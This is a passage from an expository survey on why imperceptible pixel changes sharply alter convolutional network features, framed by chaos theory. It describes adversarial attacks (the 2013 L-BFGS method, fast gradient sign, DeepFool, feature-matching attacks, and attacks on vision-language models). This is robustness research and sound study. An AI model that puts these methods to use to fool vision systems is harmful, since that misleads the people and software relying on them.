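# Why tiny input changes can sharply alter the features of convolutional networks, and whether such networks are chaotic

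## Convolutional features, measures of sensitivity, and the meaning of chaos

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a list of numbers by passing it through a stack of layers, most of which slide small grids of weights across their input. People used such networks to recognize handwritten characters in the 1990s, and they became the standard tool for image recognition after 2012, when a deep one beat the best earlier methods on ImageNet, a large photo-classification contest. The numbers a network computes along the way are its features. A classifier uses them to tell a cat from a lorry, and other software compares them to match faces or find similar photos. A change to the image too small for a person to see can change the features greatly, sometimes enough that the network misclassifies the image.

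Some researchers describe this behaviour in the language of chaos theory. "Chaotic" has a technical meaning, and a system can respond enormously to a small change without being chaotic. Explaining why the response is so large therefore does not settle whether the behaviour is chaotic.

### From pixels to features

A grayscale image enters the network as a grid of numbers, and a color image enters as three grids, called channels, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image one step at a time. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds the products to get one output value. For example, applying the kernel (−1, 1) to the row of pixels 5, 5, 9, 9 gives 0, 4, 0, so the output is nonzero only where the brightness changes. The grid of outputs is called a feature map. A real layer has dozens or hundreds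 of kernels, each with its own feature map, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on example images.

Sliding a kernel across an image is a matrix multiplication. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives an example in which a 3×3 kernel fits onto a 4×4 image in four positions. The layer is then a matrix with 4 rows, one per position, and 16 columns, one per pixel. Each row contains the same nine weights, with zeros elsewhere. Everything below about matrices therefore also applies to convolutions.

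A stack of matrices alone would be equivalent to a single matrix. To prevent that, designers put an activation function between the layers, a simple nonlinear rule that acts on each number separately. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so (−3, 2) becomes (0, 2).

Feature maps usually get smaller in deeper layers. Some of this shrinkage occurs because the kernel must fit inside the image, unless the designer pads the border with zeros. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of ten layers of 5×5 kernels, which reduce a 240×240 image to 200×200. Designers can also shrink the map deliberately by using a larger stride. With a stride of 2, the kernel moves two pixels at a time, which gives the same result as computing every output and discarding every other one. In the row above, that would keep the two zeros and discard the 4. Pooling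 slides a window over the map and records only the largest value in it, or the average. For the outputs 0 and 4, max pooling gives 4 and average pooling gives 2.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + f(x) instead of f(x). If x is (1, 2) and the layers inside the block produce (0.1, −0.2), the block passes on (1.1, 1.8). Networks made of such blocks are called ResNets, and many studies of sensitivity use them. ResNet-18, one of the smaller ones, starts with a strided convolution and a pooling layer, continues with four groups of residual blocks, and then averages each of its last 512 feature maps into a single number. The resulting 512 numbers form a feature vector, which a final layer converts into a score for each class.

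The output of any earlier layer, unrolled into a list, is also a feature vector. According to *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025), early layers tend to pick up simple features such as edges, and deeper layers pick up more abstract ones. A claim that "the features moved" is therefore incomplete without the layer they came from.

### Measuring the change and the response

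A perturbation is a small change added to the input. It may be random, or it may be adversarial, meaning that someone chose it to change the features or the output as much as possible. Two common measures of its size are the largest change to any pixel and the Euclidean length. Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and one goes up by 0.03 while the other goes down by 0.04. The largest pixel change is 0.04, and the Euclidean length is the square root of 0.03² + 0.04², which is 0.05.

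Whether we measure an input change by its largest pixel change or by its Euclidean length hardly matters for two pixels, but it matters a lot for a colour photo of 224×224 pixels, which holds 150,528 values. If every value shifts by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, the largest pixel change is about 0.004 and the Euclidean length is about 1.5. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) divides the Euclidean length by the square root of the number of values, which puts layers of different widths on the same scale and gives this shift a size of 1/255. Sensitivity figures from papers that use different measures are not directly comparable.

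For a single output, the gradient lists how fast that output changes with each input value. For example, the function x₁² + 3x₂ has gradient (4, 3) at the point (2, 1), and this gradient has length 5. A step of length 0.01 in the direction of the gradient, (0.008, 0.006), raises the output by about 0.05, and no other step of that length raises it noticeably more. At the point (0, 1) the gradient is only (0, 3), so the function is less sensitive there. A network's sensitivity likewise depends on the input image.

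Each entry in a feature vector has its own gradient. Stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian, a matrix which describes how every feature responds to small changes in every input value near a given image. If two features are 6x₁ + 4x₂ and 4x₁ + 6x₂, the Jacobian has rows (6, 4) and (4, 6). If both inputs rise by 0.01, both features rise by 0.1, a tenfold stretch. If one input rises by 0.01 and the other falls by 0.01, the features change by 0.02 in opposite directions, a twofold stretch. The factors by which the matrix stretches its principal input directions, here 10 and 2, are called its singular values.

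All other directions fall in between (changing the first input alone gives a stretch of about 7.2). Hunt and Ott's *Defining Chaos* (2015) describes the matrix as turning a ball of unit radius into an ellipsoid. The singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, and the largest is the worst-case stretch. When a few singular values are much larger than thousands of others, a random perturbation mostly misses the worst directions, while an adversarial one can be chosen to lie along them.

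Residual connections visibly affect these numbers, because the Jacobian of x + f(x) is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of f. Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, computed the Jacobians of residual blocks in two ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, and found that most of the singular values were 1, which means that a block neither stretches nor shrinks small changes in most directions.

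The Jacobian describes only the immediate surroundings of one image, while the Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs in a region. For example, a function might equal x up to x = 1 and climb fifty times as steeply after that. The inputs 0.2 and 0.4 give outputs 0.2 and 0.4, a ratio of 1, and the inputs 1.1 and 1.2 give 6 and 11, a ratio of 50. The function's global Lipschitz constant is therefore 50, but its local constant for inputs within 0.5 of 0.3 is 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the constant of a differentiable function with one output equals the greatest gradient length in the region, provided the region is convex. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

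Computing that maximum, the network's exact Lipschitz constant, is NP-hard, as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) notes, which makes it impractical for large networks. Researchers instead calculate lower and upper bounds. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) gets a lower bound from the Jacobians at sampled inputs and an upper bound by multiplying together the worst-case stretch of every layer. ReLU contributes a factor of 1 to that product, since it never moves two numbers further apart.

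The upper bound given by the product of layer norms can be far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a worst-case stretch of 10, so the bound is 100. But together they multiply both numbers by 10, so the true Lipschitz constant is 10. The bound is exact only if the direction the first layer stretches most is mapped onto the direction the next layer stretches most. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes global bounds as typically too loose to capture meaningful behaviour. An extremely large product of layer norms is therefore weak evidence that a network is extremely sensitive.

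### What counts as chaos

Chaos theory studies dynamical systems, which consist of a state and a rule that repeatedly turns the current state into the next one. Hunt and Ott acknowledge that chaos has no generally accepted definition, but its core ingredients are not much disputed. One is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, which means there is some fixed distance such that every starting state has others arbitrarily close to it whose paths eventually get further than that distance from its own. The system must also be bounded, so that its states stay within a finite region. And it must run without end, because there is no limit on how long two paths may take to separate.

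The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast the paths separate. If two states start a tiny distance d₀ apart and are a distance d(t) apart after t steps, the exponent is

λ = limit of (1/t) ln(d(t)/d₀) as t goes to infinity,

where d₀ is small enough that the gap never stops being tiny. A positive λ means exponential separation and a negative λ means that the paths converge. In a system with many dimensions there is a whole set of exponents, one for each independent direction, but a typical displacement has some component along the fastest-growing direction, so the largest exponent wins in the long run, as *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) explains. For a bounded region that a system settles into, a positive largest exponent is the usual working test for chaos.

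The doubling map is about the simplest example. Each step doubles the current number x, which lies between 0 and 1, and drops the whole-number part, giving 2x mod 1. Kent follows two starting points, 0.37 and 0.38, for five steps. Dropping the whole-number part makes 0.99 and 0.01 close neighbours, so it makes sense to measure distance around a circle of circumference 1.

| Step | From 0.37 | From 0.38 | Distance round the circle |
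|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The gap has grown 32-fold in five steps, a rate of (1/5) ln 32 = ln 2, or about 0.693 per step. It can't keep doubling, because no two points on the circle are more than 0.5 apart. On the sixth step the points land on 0.68 and 0.32, which are 0.36 apart rather than the 0.64 that another doubling would give. Starting closer together only delays the separation, and a gap of one ten-billionth takes just over thirty steps to reach the same size. Each further step of prediction requires knowing the starting point to one more binary digit.

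Applying the map x to 1000x once sends 0.37 and 0.38 to 370 and 380, so the gap between them grows from 0.01 to 10. This is a much bigger stretch than five steps of the doubling map produce, but it is not chaotic. Knowing the output to within 1 only requires knowing the input to within 0.001. Repeating the map forever would not make it chaotic either. Its exponent would be ln 1000, about 6.9, but every starting point except zero would move off towards infinity and never return. Hunt and Ott make the same point about repelling fixed points, which can have a positive exponent and yet "could not reasonably be considered chaotic". They also describe a map on the surface of a doughnut where nearby points drift apart, but only in proportion to time. Its exponents are zero, and they do not count it as chaotic.

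### Layers as time steps

To apply any of this to an image classifier, something has to play the role of time. Kent uses depth: the image is the initial state, each layer is one step, and the features after layer L are the state at time L. The natural measure is then a finite-time Lyapunov exponent. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, multiply the Jacobians of the successive layers to get the Jacobian of the whole stack at an image x, take its largest singular value σ₁(x), and define

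λ_L(x) = (1/L) ln σ₁(x).

If five layers have a combined largest singular value of 32, their finite-time exponent is ln 2, the same as for the doubling map. But the single step from x to 1000x has a finite-time exponent of 6.9, ten times as high. A positive finite-time exponent means only that the largest singular value is above 1. Kent reports positive values in trained networks, as do Storm and colleagues. The sign has a firmer meaning for wide random networks in the limit of great depth. There, a change of sign marks the order-to-chaos transition, the weight scale at which nearby inputs stop drawing together and start to separate, as in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026).

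Neural networks can be chaotic in the full sense. A standard example of chaos in many dimensions is a random network whose units feed back into one another, so that it keeps running indefinitely. An ordinary image classifier runs once from front to back and stops. Storm and colleagues also note that the weights change from layer to layer, that the number of features may change too, and that training has shaped the weights. Changing weights don't rule out the analogy, since Hunt and Ott want a definition of chaos that covers systems whose rule varies over time. The finite number of layers is a harder problem, because Hunt and Ott's own measure of chaos, expansion entropy, is also a limit as time goes to infinity. One could imagine adding layers forever, but whether the network counted as chaotic would then depend on which layers one imagined.

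Kent accepts that a network can show exponential growth only "to a finite degree and for a temporary period", but still finds the comparison with chaos useful for predicting how vulnerable a network is. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) similarly argues that transformers, the networks behind language models, have too few layers (between 6 and about 100) for the long-run notions to apply, so finite-time ones must replace them.

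In a network with a finite number of layers, the Lyapunov exponent depends on the units of the input. Recording pixel brightness from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 255 makes every singular value of the Jacobian from pixels to features 255 times larger, even though the network computes the same features. In an endless system this would not change the exponent, because ln 255 divided by the number of steps approaches zero as the steps accumulate. In an 18-layer network it adds about 0.31 per layer, which is enough to turn a mildly negative exponent positive.

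## How far features move under tiny changes

### The first adversarial perturbations

The first measurements came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who found that they could make image classifiers fail on every picture they tried by changing it almost imperceptibly. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network assign l to x + r, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimized

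c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

instead. The loss is small when the network is confident in label l, and the constant c sets how heavily the size of r counts. They used L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that follows gradients downhill, and adjusted c until the resulting r changed the label.

On AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, the perturbations had an average root-mean-square size of 0.0065 over 64 images. That is about 1.7 gray levels, where one gray level is 1/255 of the brightness range. The published altered photos all looked unchanged, but AlexNet classified every one as an ostrich.

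They also tested whether a perturbation made for one network fools another, but only on small non-convolutional networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Two networks were trained on the same half of the training images but had different layer sizes. A third had the same layer sizes as the first but was trained on the other half. The table gives the error rates of the second and third networks on digits altered to fool the first. Both got 2.1% of unaltered test digits wrong.

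| Change to the digits | Root-mean-square size | Errors with other layer sizes, same training images | Errors with same layer sizes, other training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation made for the first network | 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbation, enlarged | 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

A minimal perturbation moves the image just across the first network's boundary between two classes, so a second network with a slightly different boundary often still classifies the image correctly. Enlarging the perturbation makes the second network much more likely to misclassify it. The first network's perturbations happened to transfer best. Across all six pairings of the three networks, the minimal perturbations caused errors on 5% to 26% of digits, and the enlarged ones on 22% to 98%.

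### Copying another image's features

A label can change because the image was already near a decision boundary, so a changed label is weak evidence about how far the features moved. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attacked the features directly, without using labels. They searched for a version of a source image whose features were as close as possible to those of an unrelated guide image. No pixel value could change by more than a set limit, usually 10 out of 255.

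Most of their tests used the 4,096 features from FC7, the last layer before the class scores in Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet. They report the distance between the altered image's features and the guide's, divided by the distance between the original source's features and the guide's. The ratio is 1 if the alteration brought the features no closer to the guide's, and 0 if they match exactly.

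| Largest pixel change allowed (out of 255) | Second convolutional layer | FC7 | FC7 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At a limit of 10, the FC7 features ended up at 12% of their original distance from the guide, so they moved by at least 88% of that distance. In feature space, only 8% of the altered images stayed closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbors among the training images. In a sample of 100 pairs, Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's label 95% of the time and never the source's.

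Attacks on the label also move the features, though less thoroughly. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that most images altered this way have features closer to the target class than two classes typically are to each other. But Sabour and colleagues found that label attacks did not bring an image's features especially close to those of any natural image. Their own attacks on the features produced features that looked ordinary in every test they tried.

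The last column of the table comes from an untrained Caffenet with orthonormal weight matrices. With ordinary random weights the ratios were higher, 0.52 and 0.26 for the two smallest limits. The ratio is relative to the distance between the source's and guide's features, so if an untrained network gives all photos similar features, a small absolute movement is enough for a good match. These results therefore don't show that training has nothing to do with the effect.

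The attack did not always work. On handwritten digits and low-resolution images it often needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. On a Caffenet retrained to recognize photographic styles, it often failed to bring the image's FC7 features close to the guide's.

On average, the other networks misclassified 54% of the images made for one network, though they usually didn't give them the guide's label. Networks of that period misclassified a third or more of ordinary ImageNet photos, so they would have gotten some of the 54% wrong without any attack.

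### Measurements on current encoders

An image encoder is a network that outputs a feature vector for other software to use. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) computed the full Jacobian of seven trained encoders at each of 1,000 ImageNet photos. Three of the encoders are convolutional (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and ConvNeXt-V2) and four are transformers, including CLIP, which learned to match photos with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. According to the Jacobians, a perturbation in the most sensitive direction should move the features about 130 to 220 times as far as one of equal length in a random direction.

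That prediction holds only for extremely small perturbations. At a size of about one gray level, the squared movement along the most sensitive direction was between 0.06% (CLIP) and 3.2% (DINOv2) of the predicted value, so the features moved between about 2% and 18% as far as predicted. Random perturbations of that size typically moved the features at least as far as predicted. A perturbation along the most sensitive direction therefore moved the features roughly 40 times as far as a typical random one at most, and only about five times as far for CLIP.

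However, an attack that recomputes the gradient as it goes can do much better than one that keeps to the direction that looked best at the start. In earlier work, Sabour and colleagues optimized against the network's Jacobian at the source image instead of the network itself, and the features never got closer to the target features than about 80% of the original distance.

Szymkowiak and colleagues also ran DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and moves the image to the approximation's nearest class boundary. On four ImageNet classifiers, the first step had a median size of 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels and changed the label of 8.5% to 39.4% of the images, depending on the classifier. Saving the altered image as an ordinary file would round most of this change away. The median step sizes are far below the 1.7 gray levels of 2013, but any wrong label counts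 as a success in DeepFool, while the 2013 attack required a particular one.

Attacks on features also work against models that describe images in words. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) attacked Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA 1.5, capping the change to any pixel value at between about 0.5 and 1.3 gray levels. Their strongest attack pushed the internal features away from those of the clean image and into directions that the next layer suppresses. It damaged the descriptions more than six other attacks did, by a wide margin on Qwen2.5-VL and a narrow one on Gemma 3.

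The same altered image can affect encoders quite differently. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) compared five encoders on 15 pairs of clean and adversarial images, using cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors). The average distance was 0.13 to 0.18 for DINOv2 and about 0.05 for a version of CLIP that divides the image into a coarse 7×7 grid. A distance of 0.15 corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees, and 0.05 to about 18 degrees.

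### Random perturbations

In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, perturbations of size 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of classifications were still correct.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared the effects of adversarial and random perturbations on convolutional networks. They attacked each image by finding the shortest step along the gradient of the loss that changed its label. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long and recorded whether any of them changed the label. On networks that separate two classes of CIFAR-10 photos, the attack worked on about 90% of test images. Among those images, random perturbations changed the label of 0.17% at up to twice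 the length, 2.6% at up to five times and 41% at up to ten times. On ImageNet, the attack worked on 94% of images for ResNet-50 and 97% for VGG19, but random perturbations up to ten times as long changed the label of only 2.5% and 1.4% of those images.

Geometry explains why there should be a gap. Suppose the class boundary near an image is a flat surface at distance ε. To cross it, a perturbation needs a component of at least ε straight towards the surface, and any sideways movement is wasted. A random perturbation of length δ in n dimensions has a typical component of only about δ/√n in any given direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the square root of that is about 55. A random perturbation ten times as long as the shortest attack therefore typically covers 10/55, or 18%, of the distance to the boundary, and half the time it goes the wrong way. Sutton and colleagues prove that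 the probability of crossing is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

which here is about one in ten million.

The measured failure rates are much higher than this. If each try had a one in ten million chance of causing a failure, 2,000 tries per image should make about one image in 5,000 fail, but two in five did. One likely reason is that the attack tries only a single gradient direction, so the true distance to the boundary may be well below the recorded ε. Another is that real boundaries may bend towards the image. The flat-boundary argument explains why a gap exists better than it predicts the gap's size.

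Sutton and colleagues also show that when a small margin separates the classes, a classifier can pass many random tests and still be vulnerable to deliberate perturbations at almost every point. In their model, each class fills half of an n-dimensional ball, and the two flat faces are parallel, with the boundary midway between them. When n is large, nearly all the points in a half-ball lie within a distance of order 1/√n of its flat face. If the two faces touch, random noise moves a point towards the boundary by a distance of the same order, so random testing keeps finding errors however large n gets. If there is a fixed gap of ε between each face and the boundary, the probability that random noise moves a point across the boundary falls exponentially with n. But a deliberate perturbation only slightly longer than ε still changes the classification of almost every point.

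*Beyond False Stability* (2026) reports that across eight datasets, weak random noise moved CLIP's features slightly less for adversarial images than for clean ones, which can make an attacked image look safer than a clean one. Stronger noise moved the features of adversarial images much more than those of clean images. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) argues that adversarial images are stable under weak noise because the attack has already pushed them along the direction of strongest response, where random noise has only a tiny component. This argument relies on the Jacobian approximation, so it can only apply to very weak noise.

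Random noise can also be harmful. In *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (2016), Rodner, Simon and colleagues tested networks that distinguish similar classes, such as 200 species of birds. Setting 4% of pixel values to zero reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and by 10 for VGG19. On a flower dataset, brightness noise with a standard deviation of 16 gray levels cut AlexNet's accuracy from 87% to 44%. That noise is roughly ten times as large as the average perturbation in the 2013 attack on AlexNet, so the result is compatible with networks being much more sensitive to deliberate attacks than to random noise. For some low-contrast bird images, though, noise of a single gray level changed the top score substantially.

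### When features move less than the input

*Explaining Adversarial Examples by Local Properties of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Aghdam, Heravi and Puig, 2017) seems to contradict the idea that networks amplify small changes at all. The study tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and a ResNet on ImageNet, and two networks for traffic signs. For each network, it took 300 images that the network classified correctly with over 99% confidence and added 100 perturbations at each of a series of fixed lengths. It then correlated the distances between the perturbed images with the distances between their features. This correlation, known as a Mantel score, was between −0.1 and 0.1 for every network, so images that were relatively close together as pixels were not reliably close together as features.

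Any matrix that stretches some directions more than others can change which of two points is nearer to a third. For example, (0.01, 0) is nearer to the origin than (0, 0.03) is. A matrix that stretches the first coordinate tenfold and the second twofold moves these points to (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.06), so the second point is now nearer.

The very low correlations are also less surprising than they look, because even a well-behaved network could produce a correlation near zero when the input distances vary so little. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, random perturbations of equal length are almost perpendicular to one another, so the distances between them differ by only about a tenth of a percent.

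Aghdam and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz ratio, the distance the features moved divided by the distance the input moved. It was below 1 for most of what they call adversarial examples, a misleading term here because their perturbations were random. They rescaled the inputs and the features separately, using the smallest and largest values over thousands of images, so a ratio below 1 means that the features moved less, relative to their own range, than the pixels did. This does not rule out a large ratio in the worst direction.

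Even a worst-case ratio below 1 would not make a classifier safe, because the label depends on which direction the features move and how far they move compared with their distance from the class boundary. Suppose a perturbation of length 1.5, about one gray level at every pixel of a 224×224 photo, moves a vector of 512 features by 0.5, a ratio of one third. If the features were 0.4 from the boundary and moved straight towards it, the label would change. If they moved 0.5 in a random direction, they would typically get only about 0.5/√512, or 0.02, closer to the boundary or further from it, and the label would stay the same. Dividing every feature by 1,000 and multiplying the final layer's weights by 1,000 would reduce the ratio a thousandfold without changing any label.

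In attacks on vision-language models, how far the features move is also only weakly related to how well the attack works. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares three attacks and finds that the most successful one changed CLIP's features slightly less, on average, than the other two. Across images, the correlation between how far that attack moved the features and how well it worked was only 0.118.

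### What an explanation has to account for

Random noise does far less damage than an attack of the same size, so networks are not equally sensitive in every direction. Any explanation must account for why the large responses are concentrated in directions that random noise mostly misses. Perturbations made for one network often transfer to networks with other layer sizes and other training images. If the sensitive directions came only from accidents in one network's weights, these perturbations should affect other networks no more than random noise does. At least some of the directions must therefore come from something the networks share, such as the kind of data, the architecture or the training method.

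## Why many tiny pixel changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that misclassified images lie in tiny pockets all over image space, much as rational numbers lie among the real numbers. A random image would almost never fall into a pocket, but every image would be close to one. The classifier's output would then flip back and forth over very small distances, which is roughly what "chaotic" brings to mind.

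An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies because of an adversarial perturbation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks have adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions, which are the opposite of erratic.

### The linear account

The simplest image classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and looks at the sign of the total:

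w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose a perturbation may change each value by at most ε. To raise the total as much as possible, raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then pushes the total upwards, and the total rises by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose a color photo has 150,528 values, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is one gray level, or 1/255. If each change has the same sign as its weight, it raises the output by only about 0.00004, but together the changes raise it by about 5.9. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most contributions cancel, and the output typically moves up or down by about 0.015. The first shift is about 388 times as large as the second, and 388 is approximately the square root of 150,528.

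This mechanism can give a ratio of at most √n, and only when the weights are equal in size. With normally distributed weights the ratio would be about 310, and with only 100 nonzero weights it would be 10. The same square root appears in the flat-boundary argument of Sutton and colleagues.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers favor components such as ReLU because they behave linearly over wide ranges, which makes networks easier to train. Real networks are not linear, but if they are close enough, a perturbation calculated as if they were linear should work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates such a perturbation by computing the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss.

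"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests this on MNIST digits with a shift of a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits readable. A linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A convolutional maxout network got 87% of altered CIFAR-10 photos wrong. In the paper's best-known example, a network with 57.7% confidence that a photo showed a panda became 99.3% confident that it showed a gibbon.

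These results support the linear account only loosely. The attack succeeds if the loss ends up high enough, which can happen even if the loss curves considerably along the step. A shift of a quarter of the brightness range is also large.

In a control experiment that tests the role of the signs more directly, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random noise added to each pixel. For one network the noise always had size ε, and for the other it had any size up to ε. The networks still got 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits wrong, respectively, so training with noise had hardly helped. The dot product of random noise with any fixed weight vector averages zero, so the noisy training images almost never contain the combination of signs that causes the errors.

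The researchers also tested a radial basis function network, which is much less linear. It responds strongly only near certain points in input space. The attack still caused errors on 55.4% of digits, but the network had low confidence when it was wrong. However, such networks don't generalize well, and the deeper versions the researchers tried were hard to train.

### Linear classifiers that resist

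Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that although the effect of the perturbation grows with the number of pixels, w·x can grow with it too. The perturbation changes the label only if its effect outweighs w·x.

The photo above shows how much the alignment between image and weights matters, even when the number of values stays the same. Suppose brightness is measured from mid-gray and every value is 0.25 above or below it. If the signs of the weights have nothing to do with the image, w·x is typically about 0.97, and a change of 5.9 easily reverses its sign. But if every weight has the same sign as the value it multiplies, w·x is 376, and a change of 5.9 is less than 2% of that. To cancel it, an attacker would have to shift every value by the full 0.25, which would turn the photo a uniform gray.

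Tanay and Griffin tested the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. They trained a linear classifier at each size to separate 3s from 7s, and both had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the classifiers mislabel 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Both lengths correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra pixels barely changed how visible the perturbation was.

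They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100×100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier gave the left half weights near zero and the right half nearly equal weights. Pushing a black-sided image towards the boundary turns its right half gray, and pushing it further turns that half white. The label changes only when the image has visibly changed, even though the classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

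On ordinary digits, the linear classifier falls in between. The perturbations that fool it are visible and look like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks on ImageNet are invisible and look like fine-grained noise. So the fact that linear classifiers can also be fooled doesn't explain why deep networks are fooled so easily.

Their own explanation is that the class boundary tilts. Suppose one class lies at x₁ = 1 and the other at x₁ = −1, while x₂ stays within 0.01 of zero for every example. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ classifies every example correctly, and an attacker has to move an example a distance of 1 to change its label. Using the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ also works for every example, because 10x₂ stays within 0.1 of zero. But the boundary is then only about 0.1 from the center of each class, and the shortest path to it is almost entirely along x₂,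 a direction in which the data hardly vary.

Tanay and Griffin measure tilt as the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two class averages. The second classifier above has a tilt of about 84 degrees. They show that tilting a boundary along a direction of low variance can make adversarial examples arbitrarily strong while barely reducing accuracy. In one calculation, the data spread a thousand times less in one direction than in another, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of examples. In their experiments, a linear classifier trained with little regularization (a penalty on large weights) tilted strongly and overfitted its training data. With very strong regularization, the boundary settled midway between the class averages.

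This mathematics covers only linear classifiers. It shows that a boundary could lie close to the data without any loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the boundaries of deep networks do. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) assumes that they do, and conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

Despite the objection, the linear account is still right that a chosen perturbation has up to √n times the effect of a random one. But this doesn't explain why w·x would be small enough for a tiny perturbation to reverse its sign. To explain that, we also have to consider the weights.

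### Networks with random weights

The size of w·x can be worked out when the weights are random. If an image has d input values, scaled so that they are typically of size 1, its length is about √d. If each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, the weight vector has a length of about 1, and w·x is typically about 1 in size because most of its terms cancel. Moving the image a distance of about 1 directly against the weight vector is therefore enough to change the sign of the output.

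The perturbation's length is thus of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image. For 150,528 inputs, that is about 0.26% of the image's length. If the values of a photo typically differ from mid-gray by 64 gray levels, the perturbation changes each value by about a sixth of a gray level.

This classifier doesn't amplify perturbations. A perturbation of length 1 changes the output by at most about 1, which can be enough to change the predicted class because the original output is only about 1. The perturbation looks tiny because we compare it with the image, whose length is hundreds of times greater.

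*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) points out that a distance of order ‖x‖/√d is also close to the smallest possible. The shortest distance from x to the boundary of a linear classifier with weight vector w is |w·x| divided by the length of w. When w points in a random direction, the chance that this distance is less than a tenth of ‖x‖/√d is about 8%. So no theorem that covers random classifiers in general can guarantee a typical distance of a smaller order.

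Four papers extended this calculation from linear functions to fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. In all four, the network has a single output whose sign is the predicted class.

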